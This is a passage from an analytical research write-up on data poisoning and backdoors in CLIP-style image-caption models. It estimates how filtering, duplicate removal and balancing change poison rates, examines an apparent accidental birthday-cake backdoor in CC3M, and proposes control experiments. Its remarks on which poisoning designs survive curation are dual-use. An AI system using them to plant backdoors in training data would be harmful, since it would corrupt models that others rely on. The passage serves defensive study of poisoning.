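A filter changes the poison rate by removing clean pairs as well as poisoned ones. If it keeps a share $s_p$ of the poison and a share $s_c$ of the clean data, a small rate $\varepsilon$ becomes approximately

$$
\varepsilon' \approx \varepsilon\,\frac{s_p}{s_c}.
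$$

In the TraceGuard experiments, Li and colleagues ran a simple similarity filter on data containing a patch backdoor with false captions. The filter kept 2.6% of the poisoned pairs and 95.45% of the clean ones. With the same results, a filter would lower a dataset's poison rate from 0.01% to about 0.0003%. But a filter that keeps only the best-scoring 20% of pairs would raise the rate from 0.01% to 0.05% if every poisoned pair were among them.

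The same filter removed all the targeted poison and cut that attack's success rate on the trained model from 100% to zero. It removed only 26% of the poison from BadCLIP++, whose captions fit their images better, and lowered that attack's success rate by 4.6 percentage points.

If a filter scores a poisoned pair highly, the model may also see that pair more often in training, which could increase its effect. DataComp fixes the total amount of training, so a model trained on the best 20% of the pool sees each pair five or six times. In Shechter and Carmon's best dataset, some pairs appear up to 56 times.

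Duplicate removal should matter most for targeted poisoning, which uses the same picture repeatedly. If the developer compares images alone, only one copy would remain. But *The Devil in the Details* (2023), a study of filtering for DataComp, removed a pair only when both the image and the text were duplicates. That rule would keep every copy of a picture with a thousand different captions, and the attack needs varied captions anyway. A backdoor puts its trigger on many different images, so there may be no duplicates to find.

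The only measurement of this kind here comes from a different sort of system, in which a model searches a collection of entries when it answers questions. *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) planted false entries in that collection. For an attack that reused one image, deleting identical images cut the poisoned share of the retrieved entries from 100% to 33%. The one poisoned entry left for each question still produced the attacker's answer 54% of the time, down from 98%. The deletion made no difference to an attack that didn't reuse images.

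The effect of balancing is harder to predict. Suppose a million captions mention bananas and 1,000 of them belong to poisoned pairs. If balancing kept a random 20,000 of these captions, about 20 poisoned pairs would remain. Clean pairs would be cut at the same rate, so poison would still make up 0.1% of the banana captions. For a word below the 20,000 limit, all the poisoned pairs would stay.

No published study seems to have put poisoned image-caption pairs into raw web data, run them through the curation steps of LAION, DataComp or MetaCLIP, and trained a model on what was left, so the share of poison that survives is unknown. Li and colleagues came closest, but most of their tests used 100,000 pairs from CC3M, which Google had already cleaned. Their similarity filter also discarded only about 5% of the clean data, while DataComp's filters discard 70% or more. For text, *Pretraining Data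 Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* tracked planted web comments through collection, duplicate removal and quality filtering.

Researchers could run the missing experiment in only about 130 GPU-hours on DataComp's smallest pool, where training and testing one model takes about four hours on a single H100 GPU. They could train eight models under each of four conditions: no curation, a similarity filter, duplicate removal, and both together.

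### The birthday cakes in CC3M

Huang and colleagues ran their outlier detector on CC3M without adding any poison and found what they consider an accidental backdoor. The dataset contained 798 nearly identical pictures of a birthday cake with much the same caption: "the birthday cake with candles in the form of a number icon". These pictures made up about 0.035% of the 2.3 million pairs the group could download, more than three times the poison rate of the best-known CLIP backdoor.

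The researchers then used a computer search to recover a trigger that would make the model choose the cake caption for any picture. It worked 92.38% of the time on their own CC3M model and 98.92% of the time on a public OpenCLIP model.

These figures don't establish that the 798 pictures caused the effect, because such a search can also succeed on a model without a backdoor. Testing this requires a model known to have been trained without the cakes, and the paper doesn't include one. The OpenCLIP model was trained on CC12M instead of CC3M. Its result supports the researchers' explanation if CC12M contains the same cakes, but otherwise the 98.92% suggests that the pattern works without them.

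The only control was the search for "great white shark" patterns described earlier, which worked less than half the time. But the shark searches started from random pixels, while the cake search started from a picture of the cake, so the cake pattern may have kept enough of the cake for a model to recognise it.

The scoring makes this more likely. According to the project page, *Detect CLIP Backdoor Samples*, the researchers applied the pattern to ImageNet's validation pictures and added the cake caption as an extra option alongside the 1,000 ordinary classes. ImageNet has no class for birthday cakes, so if the altered pictures looked like a cake with candles, a model with no backdoor might choose the cake caption because it was the best description available.

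A better test would be to train two models on CC3M, one with the 798 pictures and one without, and run the same search on both from the same starting image. At about 100 GPU-hours per model, this would use less compute than many of the experiments in this field.

The detector found that hundreds of nearly identical pairs got through the cleaning of CC3M, which would be enough for a backdoor in some experiments. Their caption appears to be true, however, so they don't show that the same cleaning would let through hundreds of pairs with a false caption.

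### What can models with 19% accuracy show?

The CC3M models in these experiments classify about 17% to 19% of ImageNet pictures correctly, roughly a quarter of what OpenAI's best CLIP model achieved in 2021 and too low for anyone to deploy them as general classifiers. A linear probe on the image encoder of Huang and colleagues' CC3M model reached about 49%, so much of the weakness is in matching images to class descriptions, which is also the step that most backdoor tests measure.

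Backdoors don't only work in models with low accuracy. Huang and colleagues' patch still worked in models with 27% to 30% accuracy. *Perturb and Recover* (2026) reports a poisoned CLIP model with 57.6% accuracy and an attack success rate of 99.8%. This shows that a capable model can have a backdoor, but not how much poisoned data it takes to create one during training from scratch.

A weak model could make that rate look too low or too high. It recognizes most pictures poorly, so a trigger has little to override, and a better model might be harder to poison. But a weak model also processes captions poorly. A better one might connect varied captions about bananas more readily, which would help an attacker who can't choose the wording.

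The usual success rate also doesn't measure how much damage the attack does. When a model classifies only 19% of pictures correctly, most successful attacks replace one wrong answer with another. An attack that succeeds on 50% of pictures overall could be succeeding on only 10% of the pictures that the model would otherwise get right and 59% of the rest (0.19 × 10% + 0.81 × 59% ≈ 50%). The same attack might succeed far less often on a model that gets most pictures right. Researchers could check this without any extra training by reporting the success rate separately for pictures that the model classifies correctly without the trigger.

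DataComp's 128-million-pair pool would allow a more realistic test. Shechter and Carmon's best model trained on data from that pool reached 40.1% on ImageNet, about twice the accuracy of the CC3M models. Its training data had also gone through the kind of filtering that most poisoning experiments omit.
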